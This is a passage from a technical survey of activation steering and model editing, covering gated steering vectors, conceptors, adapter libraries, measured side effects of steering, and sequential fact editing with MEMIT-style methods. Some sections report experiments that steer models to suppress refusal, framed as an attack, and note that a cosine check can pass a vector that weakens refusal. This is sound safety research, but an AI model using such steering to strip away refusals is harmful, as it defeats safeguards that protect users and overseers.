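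Each gate would have to misfire on only one prompt in 10,000 to bring the average down to one unwanted intervention per hundred prompts. To be 95% confident that a gate's misfire rate is that low, a developer would need to test it on about 30,000 harmless prompts and see no misfires. Lee and colleagues tested on 500.

Real gates are unlikely to be independent. The average stays at one error per prompt, but the errors bunch together. In the extreme case, all 100 gates open on the same 1% of prompts, so those prompts get a hundred vectors at once and the other 99% get none. Gates for related topics would probably fall between independence and this extreme, since a harmless question about the history of chemical weapons could open the gates for weapons, crime and poisons together. Canesse and colleagues leave to future work how such errors build up over many repairs.

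A developer can limit the damage by capping the number of items applied at once, for example to the three whose gates give the highest confidence scores. The cap prevents the model from receiving a hundred vectors, but a gate that fires by mistake can still displace an item needed for the prompt.

### Gates that act on each token

A prompt-level gate steers either the whole answer or none of it. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, instead give every steering vector a gate that sets its strength separately for each token. Their method, MAT-Steer, works on the output of the attention part of one layer. If h is now that output for one token, the steered version is

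h′ = h + g₁(h)v₁ + … + gₖ(h)vₖ, with gᵢ(h) = σ(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so each gate is a small linear probe whose output becomes a steering strength. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the output of the gate for bias should be high on "harmed" and close to 0 on "the". After the addition, the method rescales h′ to the length of h.

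Training sets all the gates and vectors together, using good and bad example answers for each attribute. It minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

- *Matching*: the distance between the steered activations of the bad examples and the activations of the good ones. The measure compares whole distributions, including their spread, so the examples need not come in pairs.
- *Preservation*: the sum of gᵢ(h)² over the good examples of attribute i, which discourages steering where nothing is wrong.
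- *Sparsity*: the sum of |gᵢ(h)| over the bad examples of attribute i, which keeps most gates nearly shut on most tokens.
- *Orthogonality*: the sum of the squared cosines between every two vectors.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Nguyen and colleagues trained the method for truthfulness, toxicity and bias at once. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 61.9% on a truthfulness test, from 48.1% to 57.6% on a toxicity test and from 51.8% to 60.3% on a bias test, beating fine-tuning and the other steering methods on all three. In a separate experiment on five attributes of writing quality, GPT-4 chose its answers over those of the strongest competing method 55.8% of the time. Radevski and colleagues, who work on steering tokens, object that the study never compares the method with writing the desired behaviours into the prompt.

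With the matching term alone, accuracy on the truthfulness test was 53.8%. Adding a single penalty raised it to 54.4% for orthogonality, 55.5% for preservation and 56.7% for sparsity. Limiting when the vectors act therefore helped more than making them perpendicular. This is consistent with other results, where orthogonality has also helped little when developers simply add vectors together.

The joint training makes a library hard to maintain. Radevski and colleagues point out that the orthogonality constraint requires the developer to know all the behaviours in advance, and that adding one means recomputing every vector. The matching term also makes the vectors depend on each other, because it scores their sum. If someone later replaces only the toxicity vector, the bias vector is still tuned to work with the old one, and tokens that open both gates may get too much or too little steering.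 Each training batch also holds 32 examples per attribute, so a library of 100 attributes would need batches of 3,200.

The training also doesn't directly penalise a gate for opening on unrelated text, because the preservation and sparsity terms for an attribute use only that attribute's own examples. Nguyen and colleagues tried at most five attributes, and with a hundred gates the small openings on irrelevant tokens could matter.

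Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues avoid the joint training. In their method, DSAS, the developer makes a steering vector by any means and then trains a separate gate for it at each layer. The gate is a logistic regression that separates 32 sentences showing the unwanted behaviour from 32 neutral ones. For each token, its output g between 0 and 1 mixes the original activation with the fully steered one:

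h′ = (1 − g)h + g(h + αv) = h + gαv

Adding this gate to a plain steering vector cut the toxicity score of Qwen2.5-7B from 14.2% to 9.8%, under the same limits on the loss of fluency and MMLU accuracy. The gate allows stronger steering where it is needed because it steers most other tokens only slightly. A new intervention needs only its own vector and gates, and the developer can replace one intervention without retraining the others.

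When the training data are uninformative, the gate stays near 0.5 everywhere. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this a fairly safe failure because it amounts to ordinary steering at reduced strength. That is reasonable for a single vector, but a hundred perpendicular unit vectors, each applied at half strength, would have a sum of length 5. The method can optionally skip layers where the gate's accuracy is low, and a large library would probably need this option.

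Independent training also means that a gate is trained on unsteered activations but runs on steered ones. With one item, the mismatch tends to correct itself, because steering at an early layer makes the activation look less toxic, which closes the later gates. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained the gates and steering together on steered activations. This version did about as well as the separately trained gates, so the mismatch seems to matter little for a single item.

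When several items are in use, a gate's score can also be changed by an unrelated item's vector. Adding αv upstream changes a linear gate's score by roughly α(w·v), where w is the gate's weight vector, and this can open a gate that the prompt alone would have left shut. One item's misfire can then cause another's. A developer can prevent this within a single pass over the prompt by computing every gate's score at an early layer, before any item acts. Gates that are also evaluated during generation will still be affected by earlier steering, because it has changed the text and activations used to compute their scores.

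### Adjusting strength as the text grows

The need for steering can also change during an answer. Once a vector has made the model begin in Italian, the words already written tend to keep it in Italian, so a strong push is no longer necessary. Scalena and colleagues (2024) developed a method called dynamic activation composition, which adjusts the steering strength at each token. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, and steers more strongly when the difference is larger. It sets a separate strength for each property, such as language or formality.

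This method needs no trained gate, so adding a property doesn't affect the others. But its comparison measures how much a vector would change the text, not whether anyone wants the change. A vector for Italian would greatly alter an English answer, so it would get a high strength if it were switched on by mistake. The comparisons also require extra runs of the model, which would take a lot of compute for a hundred properties at every token. The method therefore suits a handful of items that something else has already selected. Radevski and colleagues add that Scalena and colleagues reported quantitative results but no baseline.

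### Combining regions instead of vectors

Once a developer knows which items a request needs, there are alternatives to adding their vectors. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, replace the vector with a matrix that describes the whole region of activations associated with a task. They collect activations from examples of the task and compute their correlation matrix R. The conceptor is then

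C = R(R + γ⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and γ is a setting called the aperture. Steering replaces h with βCh, where β is a scale factor. The effect is a soft projection. A direction in which the examples have mean square λ keeps a share λ/(λ + γ⁻²) of its length. With γ = 0.1, the value that usually worked best, γ⁻² is 100, so a direction with λ = 900 keeps 90% and one with λ = 1 keeps about 1%.

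Conceptors have their own versions of the logical operations:

- NOT C = I − C
- C₁ OR C₂ is the conceptor computed from R₁ + R₂
- C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

If one conceptor keeps 90% of a direction and another keeps 10%, their AND keeps about 10% of it and their OR keeps about 90%. These operations combine the targets of steering, whereas the OR in CAST combines the conditions that determine when to steer.

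Postmus and Abreu tested AND on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, using three tasks that each combined two simpler tasks, such as giving the antonym of a word in French. The combined conceptors beat the average of two steering vectors on all three. On French antonyms, they even beat a single vector made from examples of the combined task. The tasks each combined only two functions and had short, simple answers, so the results show little about tone or refusal.

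An engineer can compute a new conceptor from its own examples alone, without changing the stored ones. But AND can fail by shrinking a direction that every conceptor needs. If k conceptors each keep 90% of that direction, their AND keeps 1/(1 + k/9) of it, which is 82% for two, 47% for ten and 8% for a hundred. A larger β can restore the overall length, but it also enlarges everything else that remains. Conceptors also take up more storage than vectors. At 32-bit precision, a conceptor for 4,096 dimensions takes 67 MB and a vector about 16 KB, so a hundred conceptors would need 6.7 GB for a single layer. Multiplying a conceptor into the model's weights saves time but makes it harder to switch on and off for individual requests.

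### Reusing a few shared directions

A library can also store fewer directions than it has tasks. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, build five steering vectors for a whole domain and describe each task by how much of each vector it needs. For reasoning tasks, the five are the Big Five personality traits. For safety tasks, they are fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness. The steering itself is ordinary addition:

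h′ = h + α₁v₁ + … + α₅v₅

Han and colleagues find the five strengths using 12 examples of the task, a balanced mix of ones the model gets right and ones it gets wrong without steering. A search procedure called Bayesian optimisation tries different strengths, rewarding those that make the correct answer more likely on the failed examples and heavily penalising any that turn a right answer into a wrong one. The average improvement over nine tasks and three models was 8.2%. The largest gain on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was in coding, where the score rose from 59.1 to 72.3.

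For a hundred tasks in one domain, the library would hold five directions and 500 strengths, and a new task would need only a short search. But the tasks share directions, so if a developer improves the refusal vector, every stored set of strengths that uses it may be wrong, and the developer has to search again for all of them.

The method fails when the directions do not suit the task. Using the safety vectors for reasoning made performance much worse on every reasoning task, although adding a few irrelevant vectors to the right set did little harm. The best strengths can also be counterintuitive, which makes them hard to choose by hand. To reduce bias, for example, the search lowered the strength of the fairness direction.

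Han and colleagues applied one task's settings at a time. Two tasks from the same domain would have to share a five-dimensional space, and adding their strengths together could cancel an adjustment that one task requires. The method has no gate, so the application must keep track of which task it is running.

### Training the combination itself

The designs above combine items with a fixed formula, whereas Radevski and colleagues train a component solely to combine them. Their steering tokens are learned vectors inserted into the prompt like extra words, so they act on the model's input rather than its later activations.

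Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers make a token for each behaviour, such as "answer in Spanish". They run the frozen model on a question with the written instruction, then on the same question with the token replacing the instruction, and adjust the token until both runs give similar probabilities for the answer. In the second stage, they freeze all the behaviour tokens and train one composition token to go between them, using pairs of behaviours and the same comparison against written instructions.

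Radevski and colleagues made 15 behaviour tokens and left four out of the second stage to test what happens when someone adds a token later. On pairs that included at least one of these four, Qwen3-8B met both constraints 76.9% of the time with the composition token, 71.8% with written instructions and 62.1% with the behaviour tokens alone. With three behaviours, the rates were 59.5%, 54.0% and 33.2%. Using tokens and instructions together raised the three-behaviour result to 62.9%.

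A new behaviour therefore needs one new token, while the composition token and the others can stay the same. This is a clear advantage over MAT-Steer, but on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tokens did slightly worse than instructions on the same kinds of pairs and triples. Tokens were also more sensitive to order. With three behaviours on Qwen3-8B, the gap between the best and worst order averaged 25.5 percentage points for tokens and 18.1 for instructions. A library would have to fix and test an order for each combination. The main experiments cover at most three behaviours.

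### Adapters that run one at a time

Adapter libraries usually avoid combining adapters by running one at a time. Merging adapters works to some extent but seems to perform much worse on unfamiliar combinations. Radevski and colleagues merged adapters for pairs of behaviours and got 81.5% on the pairs they used to train the composition token, but only 44.8% on the others. In all three of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a router that selected among adapters beat a merged adapter, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

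Most of the extra computation in switching adapters comes from processing the conversation again. As a transformer processes text, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each token at each layer, which attention uses when processing later tokens. With this *KV cache*, the model doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text for every new token. An ordinary LoRA adapter changes the activations from which the model computes keys and values, and often the matrices that produce them, so the adapted model cannot simply reuse the base model's cache. The serving software has to rebuild the cache from the conversation whenever it switches to a different adapter.

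IBM's Activated LoRA switches the adapter on partway through the text. The model uses its base weights W before a short marker called the invocation sequence, and W + BA from the marker onward. The keys and values before the marker are identical to the base model's, so the adapter can reuse the existing cache. Suppose an application runs ten different checks on a 10,000-token conversation that the base model has already processed. Ordinary adapters would have to reprocess about 100,000 tokens in total, while activated ones would process only the markers and their own short outputs.

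The developer has to train the adapter in the same arrangement, using the base weights for tokens before the marker. An ordinary adapter is trained with keys and values that it helped compute, so it may work badly with those computed by the base model alone.

The Granite Libraries, IBM's adapter collections for Granite 4.1, organise adapters by function. One function rewrites a search query, for example, and another judges whether a question can be answered from a set of documents. An application calls a function by name, and the software looks up the adapter trained for that function on the base model in use. The function's name can stay the same across base models, but each base model needs its own adapter for that function.

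Adding a function means training one adapter, and the others need no change. Errors are also milder than with independent gates, because if the application or a router chooses wrongly, the model runs only one unsuitable adapter, however large the library is. But a request that needs three functions has to call them in turn, and a mistake by the first can mislead the next. All the adapters also depend on the same base model, so replacing it affects the whole library, even if each adapter rarely runs.

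## How one steering vector changes other behaviours and capabilities

Using steering vectors one at a time keeps them from interfering with each other, but a single vector can still have side effects. A difference-of-means vector picks up everything that differs between its two sets of examples. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from earlier research: a vector for happiness could make a model comply with harmful requests, and steering towards awareness of gender bias made age bias worse.

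### Measuring every side effect of a vector

Researchers usually check for side effects on a few hand-picked measures. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered 67 behaviours one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured the effect of each on all the others. The behaviours include asking clarifying questions, commenting code, empathy, humour and strictness in refusing.

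For each behaviour, they built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer, at every token. The measurement had four steps:

1. Find the widest range of steering strengths, from negative to positive, at which the text stays fluent.
2. Choose five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generate four answers at each, for 96 prompts. The prompts cover six contexts, such as coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests.
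3. Have a separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt and behaviour, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases, then average the slopes over the prompts.

The average slopes form a *cross-effect matrix*, in which the entry Mᵢⱼ (row i, column j) is the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j. Multiplying Mᵢⱼ by the width of the range of steering strengths for behaviour i gives the total change in behaviour j's score from the most negative strength to the most positive. A developer who steers in only one direction from zero would see roughly half of that change.

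Some entries will look like side effects by chance. Each Gemma matrix has 3,432 possible side effects to test, and testing at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 170 of them even if steering did nothing. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter cutoff so that only about 5% of the flagged effects should be false.

This took about 128,000 answers per model (67 × 96 × 20), each with 67 scores. Generating and scoring them takes around 200 GPU-hours per model, based on the running times that Ong and colleagues list.

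### How common side effects are

A vector counted as working if it moved the behaviour it was meant to change in the right direction. Fifty-two vectors worked on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen. Of these vectors' possible side effects, 33% were significant on Gemma-3-4B and about half were on the other two models, which amounts to 22 to 33 significant side effects per vector.

Most side effects of steering are modest, with a median significant effect of 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Only 7% of the significant effects on Gemma-3-4B exceeded half a point, compared with 22% to 23% on the larger models. The largest on Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, where steering the model to explain its policies clearly also made it volunteer more suggestions. Steering with random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points in a small test, so the side effects do not come from merely disturbing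 the model.

One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. It runs from terse answers to elaborate ones with more examples, background and unrequested suggestions. Most vectors push the model towards one end or the other, so a developer who only wants shorter answers may also get less helpful ones. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 and the score for initiative by 0.90.

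The vectors that lengthened answers most also moved the model furthest along the axis, with a correlation of about 0.93. The axis remained after Ong and colleagues removed the usual relationship between length and scores, so it reflects more than a judge's preference for long text. About half of the significant effects came mostly from other patterns, and on the Gemma models these included most of the effects on safety behaviours.

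The scores come from a language model, which limits how far to trust them. A second judge from another model family ranked the answers almost identically. But when one of the researchers rated 15 of the main behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge reached the researchers' target on only four.

### Why cosine does not warn of side effects

The side effects of steering often depend on which of two behaviours is steered. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two steering vectors align, but it can't capture this difference because it is the same whichever vector comes first. It is therefore an incomplete way to predict whether steering one behaviour will also increase the other.

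On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer has room for caveats, while an answer that starts with what the model doesn't know tends to stop early. Among pairs of behaviours where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A symmetric measure gives the same value in both directions, so using it to predict the signs gets one of the two wrong in every such pair.

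Asymmetry is only part of the problem. An otherwise perfect symmetric measure would still get 87% to 91% of the signs right among pairs with two significant effects. Real cosines did far worse at predicting the size and sign of effects together, explaining 6% of the variation on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but the best version differed between models, and finding it required the matrix that the shortcut is supposed to replace.

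Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation, in any of the three models, between a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. Some developers treat a low cosine as evidence that a new vector will leave refusals alone, but this check can pass a vector that weakens refusal.

Braun and colleagues found the same kind of asymmetry in a smaller experiment, in which they steered summaries for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering for toxicity also made the sentiment more negative, but steering for sentiment barely changed toxicity. They saw few other side effects, but they measured only those four properties and general text quality, so they could have missed others.

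### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict a vector's side effects without applying it. For each pair of behaviours, their method uses a steering vector for the behaviour being steered and a probe for the one that might change.

They start with 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers from the unsteered model and record the activations at two layers, the one where they would add the vector and another four or five layers later. For each behaviour j, they train a linear probe rⱼ on the later layer to predict the judge's score. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones, which they call a propagation map. The forecast is

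predicted effect of i on j = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

Wvᵢ estimates what the added vector becomes by the later layer, and the dot product measures how much that would change the probe's score for behaviour j.

A two-dimensional toy example shows that the forecast can be asymmetric. Suppose W changes nothing, the steering vectors are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the probes are r₁ = (1, −2) and r₂ = (1, 1). The predicted effect of steering behaviour 1 on behaviour 2 is v₁·r₂ = 1, while the predicted effect of steering behaviour 2 on behaviour 1 is v₂·r₁ = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The cosine between the steering vectors is 0.6 in both directions.

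The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for vectors whose measured effects the researchers held back. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking. The tests use only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably.

| Method | What it needs | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
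| Propagation map and probes | Unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar measured vector | Matrix for other vectors | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | Repeated measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Ong and colleagues also checked whether the forecast got the direction of side effects right. Among the tenth it predicted to be largest, it was right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. Cosine scored 66%, 75% and 67% in the same kind of test, and the difference between it and the forecast was too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast's advantages over cosine are that it ranks effects better and covers every behaviour. Cosine needs a steering vector for both behaviours, and 15 to 20 of the 67 behaviours had no working vector.

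The forecast cannot usefully estimate the size of an effect, and it misses most of the large ones. Its top tenth of predictions contained only 18% to 23% of the largest tenth of measured effects, although it got the direction right for at least 90% of those. The size of a side effect depends mostly on which behaviour changes. Some behaviours change whatever the developer steers, so listing the most sensitive ones found large effects more often than the forecast did, but making that list requires measurements from other vectors.

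Maintainers who already have a matrix of measured side effects for some of a library's vectors can better predict the side effects of new ones. The third method in the table finds the measured vector with the highest cosine similarity to the new one and copies its side effects. This works reasonably well because similar vectors tend to have similar side effects, even though the cosine similarity of two vectors is a poor guide to how each affects the other's target behaviour. Combining the copied effects with the forecast improved the ranking further.

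The propagation map is also useful for screening whole vectors. Vectors with a longer Wv tended to have larger side effects overall, with correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Differences in the steering strengths that Ong and colleagues used explain part of this relationship. After they corrected for these differences, it was still clear on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen but uncertain on Gemma-3-4B.

### Side effects on safety

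Most of the 67 behaviours concern style and helpfulness. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested side effects on safety with 18 datasets and five steering methods. Some of the methods add a vector and others project one out. The main models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In separate experiments, they reduced hallucination, reduced bias, and suppressed refusal as an attacker might.

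For each experiment, they took every test outside the steered area and compared the score before steering, y, with the score after, y′. They combined the changes into one number, which they call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²)

Squaring gives large changes much more weight. If four scores change by +2, −2, 0 and −10 points, the average change is −2.5, but the entanglement is √27, or 5.2.

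The table shows entanglement in percentage points, averaged over models and methods, with the share of the squared change that was harmful in brackets. Normative judgement here means moral questions, and social behaviours include sycophancy, bias towards particular brands, posing as a human and trying to prolong conversations.

| Steering goal | Social behaviours | Normative judgement | Honesty and factuality | Reasoning |
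|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress refusal | 12.9 (99%) | 9.7 (92%) | 6.6 (30%) | 0.9 (93%) |
| Reduce hallucination | 4.2 (62%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.1 (61%) | 1.1 (91%) |
| Reduce bias | 3.7 (67%) | 3.4 (93%) | 3.1 (76%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Harmful changes made up 84.3% of this entanglement, although only 515 of the 990 changes (52%) made a score worse. Another 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful share is higher than 52% because the harmful changes were larger on average, and squaring gives larger changes more weight. In the example with four scores, only two changes are harmful, but they account for 96% of the squared change. Suppressing refusal, which is itself an attack, caused the largest harm. But even when the goal was to reduce hallucination or bias, the harmful share was between 52% and 93% in every area tested.

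In *SteeringSafety*, the side effects of steering were hard to predict from its goal. Steering to reduce hallucination shifted Gemma's answers to political questions to the left and Llama's to the right. One version of the paper puts the largest shifts at 28% and 25%, while the conference abstract puts them at 19% and 21%. In another experiment, two methods improved Llama's moral judgements but worsened its social bias.

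Different vectors for the same job can also have different side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to invent fewer facts, one method also made it more faithful to documents in the prompt, and another made it less faithful. Developers therefore have to record side effects for each vector in a library. If they replace a vector with one built by another method, the old measurements may no longer apply, even if the new vector does its main job equally well.

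Limiting when and how strongly a vector acts reduces its side effects. In their standard set-up, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without that filter, steering for refusal and hallucination worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. Replacing the filter with a CAST gate kept the stronger effect on refusal and returned entanglement to near the standard level. The gate worked poorly for bias because the test prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it, so it applied the vector too often.

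The cause of these side effects is still uncertain. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so directions for unrelated concepts overlap. Hiramatsu and colleagues suggest that the vector itself may combine several concepts, because the positive and negative examples used to compute it differ in several ways. They matched each positive activation with a similar negative one and trained a small network to break the differences into a few recurring directions. In a vector for unsafe answers, they found components related to refusing requests, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. If mixed vectors are the main cause, developers can reduce side effects by removing the unwanted components, but overlap inside the model would be harder to fix.

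### What steering costs in fluency, knowledge and reasoning

The steering strength at which text stops being fluent varies widely between models, so a strength that barely affects one model could ruin another's output. Ong and colleagues expressed strength as a fraction of the typical activation length and looked for the point where perplexity rose by more than 20% or the text became repetitive. Depending on the behaviour, the limit was between 0.8% and 6% on Gemma-3-4B, 2% and 10% on Gemma-3-12B, and 30% and 80% on Qwen2.5-7B.

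Braun and colleagues measured how steering degraded summaries written by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. A strength of 1 adds the average difference between the two sets of examples. On Llama 8B, quality under sentiment steering was stable up to about 1.5 and then fell steadily, while under toxicity steering it dropped sharply above 1. Above 2, all the models got substantially worse. They first invented facts that suited the steering, such as good news to match a positive tone, and at higher strengths they repeated words related to the target. Perplexity may not reveal the invented facts, because they can be fluent. Strong steering degraded larger models less.

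Combining the vector with an instruction allows weaker steering. On Gemma 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a matching instruction changed sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 without one.

Losses in reasoning can be much larger. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors that make a model mention a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, whatever the user asks. They then tested the steered models on short versions of MMLU and of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 50 concepts.

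| Model | Test | Unsteered | Instruction | Vector on all tokens | Vector on four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Knowledge | 54.0 | 53.7 | 41.5 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Maths | 79.0 | 61.0 | 10.7 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Knowledge | 74.0 | 62.1 | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Maths | 93.0 | 88.6 | 8.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Knowledge | 74.0 | 63.8 | 41.1 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Maths | 97.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 78.2 |

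Steering every token nearly eliminated the ability to solve maths problems, even in the largest model. Some of the loss comes from the task itself, since a model that has to mention a bridge while doing arithmetic will make more mistakes. But an instruction to mention the concept creates the same distraction, and it lowered Qwen's score by only 3.6 points.

These results seem to contradict *SteeringSafety*, where reasoning scores changed by about 1 point, but the tests were very different. *SteeringSafety* used multiple-choice questions and let the model generate only one token, so steering could not disrupt multi-step reasoning. It also excluded settings that disturbed ordinary text. Bao and colleagues had the model work through problems while a strong vector pushed every token towards an unrelated subject. A developer who checks capabilities only with multiple-choice questions could miss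 most of the damage, since on Qwen the same vectors lowered scores by 33 points on MMLU but 90 on maths.

### Steering only the prompt

The last column of the table comes from a method that Bao and colleagues call a prompt-only steering vector. It adds the vector to only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, so it doesn't directly distort the activations at each generated token. The steering still affects the answer through the altered tokens' entries in the KV cache.

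Steering only the prompt recovered 58% to 79% of the maths accuracy lost when steering every token. It recovered almost all of the lost knowledge performance on the smallest model, about half on Qwen and hardly any on Gemma 2 9B. On the Gemma models, some of the recovery may come from weaker steering, because the maths prompts were about 1,000 tokens long and altering four tokens had less influence on them. The prompt-only vectors scored 0.36 and 0.49 out of 2 for steering quality on these prompts, against 0.66 and 0.64 for the all-token vectors. On Qwen, the prompt-only vector did better on both steering quality (1.04 against 0.75) and maths.

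On short, everyday instructions, prompt-only vectors also beat all-token ones on all three models, with a score of 1.05 against 0.92 on Qwen. The main weakness of prompt-only vectors is that users can override them more easily. When the prompt included an instruction to avoid the concept, the strongest all-token vectors were the hardest to override. At 80% or 50% of their strength, those vectors gave a worse trade-off between resisting such prompts and keeping capabilities than prompt-only steering did.

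A developer would have to retrain an existing library of difference-of-means vectors to use it this way. Bao and colleagues found that the best direction for steering only the prompt differs from the best direction for steering every token, and they trained each vector together with its strength, using 72 example answers per concept. They tested the vectors one at a time, so it's unknown how well several would work on the same four tokens.

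### From single effects to a library

Ong and colleagues also steered one behaviour at a time. The simplest guess for a combination is that side effects add up. If vectors i and k run at strengths a and b, behaviour j would change by

aMᵢⱼ + bMₖⱼ

No one appears to have tested this for a large matrix, and there are reasons to doubt it. Each row covers only strengths that are safe for one vector alone, and a sum of vectors can exceed them. Even with one vector, effects were not always proportional to strength. They departed significantly from a straight line in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, although the curvature was usually small.

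If side effects add up, the axis from elaborate to terse answers could cause problems in a large library. Suppose ten vectors for unrelated jobs each raise the score for initiative by 0.125, half the median significant effect on the larger models. Together they would raise it by 1.25 points on a scale that spans 3. Each vector could pass its own test while the combination made answers long and full of unrequested advice. Vectors that push in opposite directions could also cancel, so a brevity vector could stop working when several others are on.

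Measuring combinations directly soon becomes impractical. With 96 prompts and 20 answers per prompt, a matrix for 100 items takes 192,000 answers. Testing all 4,950 pairs the same way would take about 9.5 million. A developer would therefore have to use the single-item matrix to choose which pairs to test.

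## What happens when many edits are written into the weights

A model edit stays in the weights, unlike a steering vector, whose side effects end when the serving software stops adding it. Each new edit therefore starts from weights that earlier edits have changed. Researchers have written thousands of facts into one model this way, far more than the number of steering vectors combined in any experiment. Most methods ruin the model within a few hundred to a few thousand edits. Several papers from 2026 explain why and test repairs.

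### How an edit gets into a weight matrix

The most widely studied methods are called *locate-then-edit*. They find the layers that matter most for recalling facts, usually feed-forward blocks early in the model, and change one matrix in each. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes the procedure.

A feed-forward block has two matrices. The first produces an intermediate vector k, the *key*, and the second, W, turns the key into an output v = Wk, the *value*. W therefore works like a store that returns a value for each key. An edit takes three steps:

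1. Run a prompt such as "The president of the United States is" and record the key at the last token of the subject, here "States".
2. Use gradient descent to find a value that makes the model give the desired answer.
3. Change W so that it returns the new value for that key and nearly the old values for other keys.

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, performs the third step for many facts at once. Let the columns of K be the new keys and the columns of V the new values. K₀ holds keys from ordinary text, which represent what the model already knows. MEMIT chooses the change Δ that minimises

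‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the disturbance to old ones. The usual λ is 15,000. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

Δ = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

R = V − WK is the residual, the gap between the desired values and those W returns now.

A one-number example shows the trade-off. Suppose W = 2, the key is 1 and the desired value is 5, so R = 3. If λK₀K₀ᵀ is 1, then Δ = 3/(1 + 1) = 1.5, which is only half the change needed. If ordinary text hardly uses this key and λK₀K₀ᵀ is 0.01, then Δ = 2.97, which is almost all of it. In a full-sized matrix, MEMIT makes its changes mostly along directions that ordinary text uses little.

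### Adding edits one after another

New facts rarely arrive in one batch. In *sequential editing*, a developer applies an edit, keeps the new weights and repeats the process. The simplest approach uses only the newest key and residual each time:

ΔWₜ = rₜkₜᵀ(kₜkₜᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Nothing in this formula protects earlier edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to put 100 answers into Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20. Accuracy on the first batch fell sharply as later batches were added, and MEMIT also became worse at adding new answers.

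*History-aware* editing adds the keys of all earlier edits to the matrix in brackets:

ΔWₜ = rₜkₜᵀ(kₜkₜᵀ + Σkₛkₛᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹, summing over s < t

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) compared the two rules on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. After 2,000 edits with the simple rule, the model was ruined and none of the edits worked. With the history term, 95.6% of the edits worked and the model's MMLU score was almost the same as after 300 edits.

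Surprisingly, protecting old edits also protects general ability. *BetaEdit* attributes this to overlapping keys. When two edits have similar keys, the simple rule changes the weights twice in similar directions, and these changes add up over thousands of edits. The history term shrinks each update along directions that earlier edits have used, so the total change is smaller. The paper proves this for edits that do not conflict. Doubling λ, or protecting random keys instead of the real ones, also reduced the total change somewhat but made the edits less successful.

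### Why the weights deteriorate

Editing can make a matrix's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, very large. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the norm of one GPT-J matrix rose from 105.5 to 20,947 over 10,000 MEMIT edits.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, trace this growth to a feedback loop. For the simplest kind of update, which leaves out K₀, they show that

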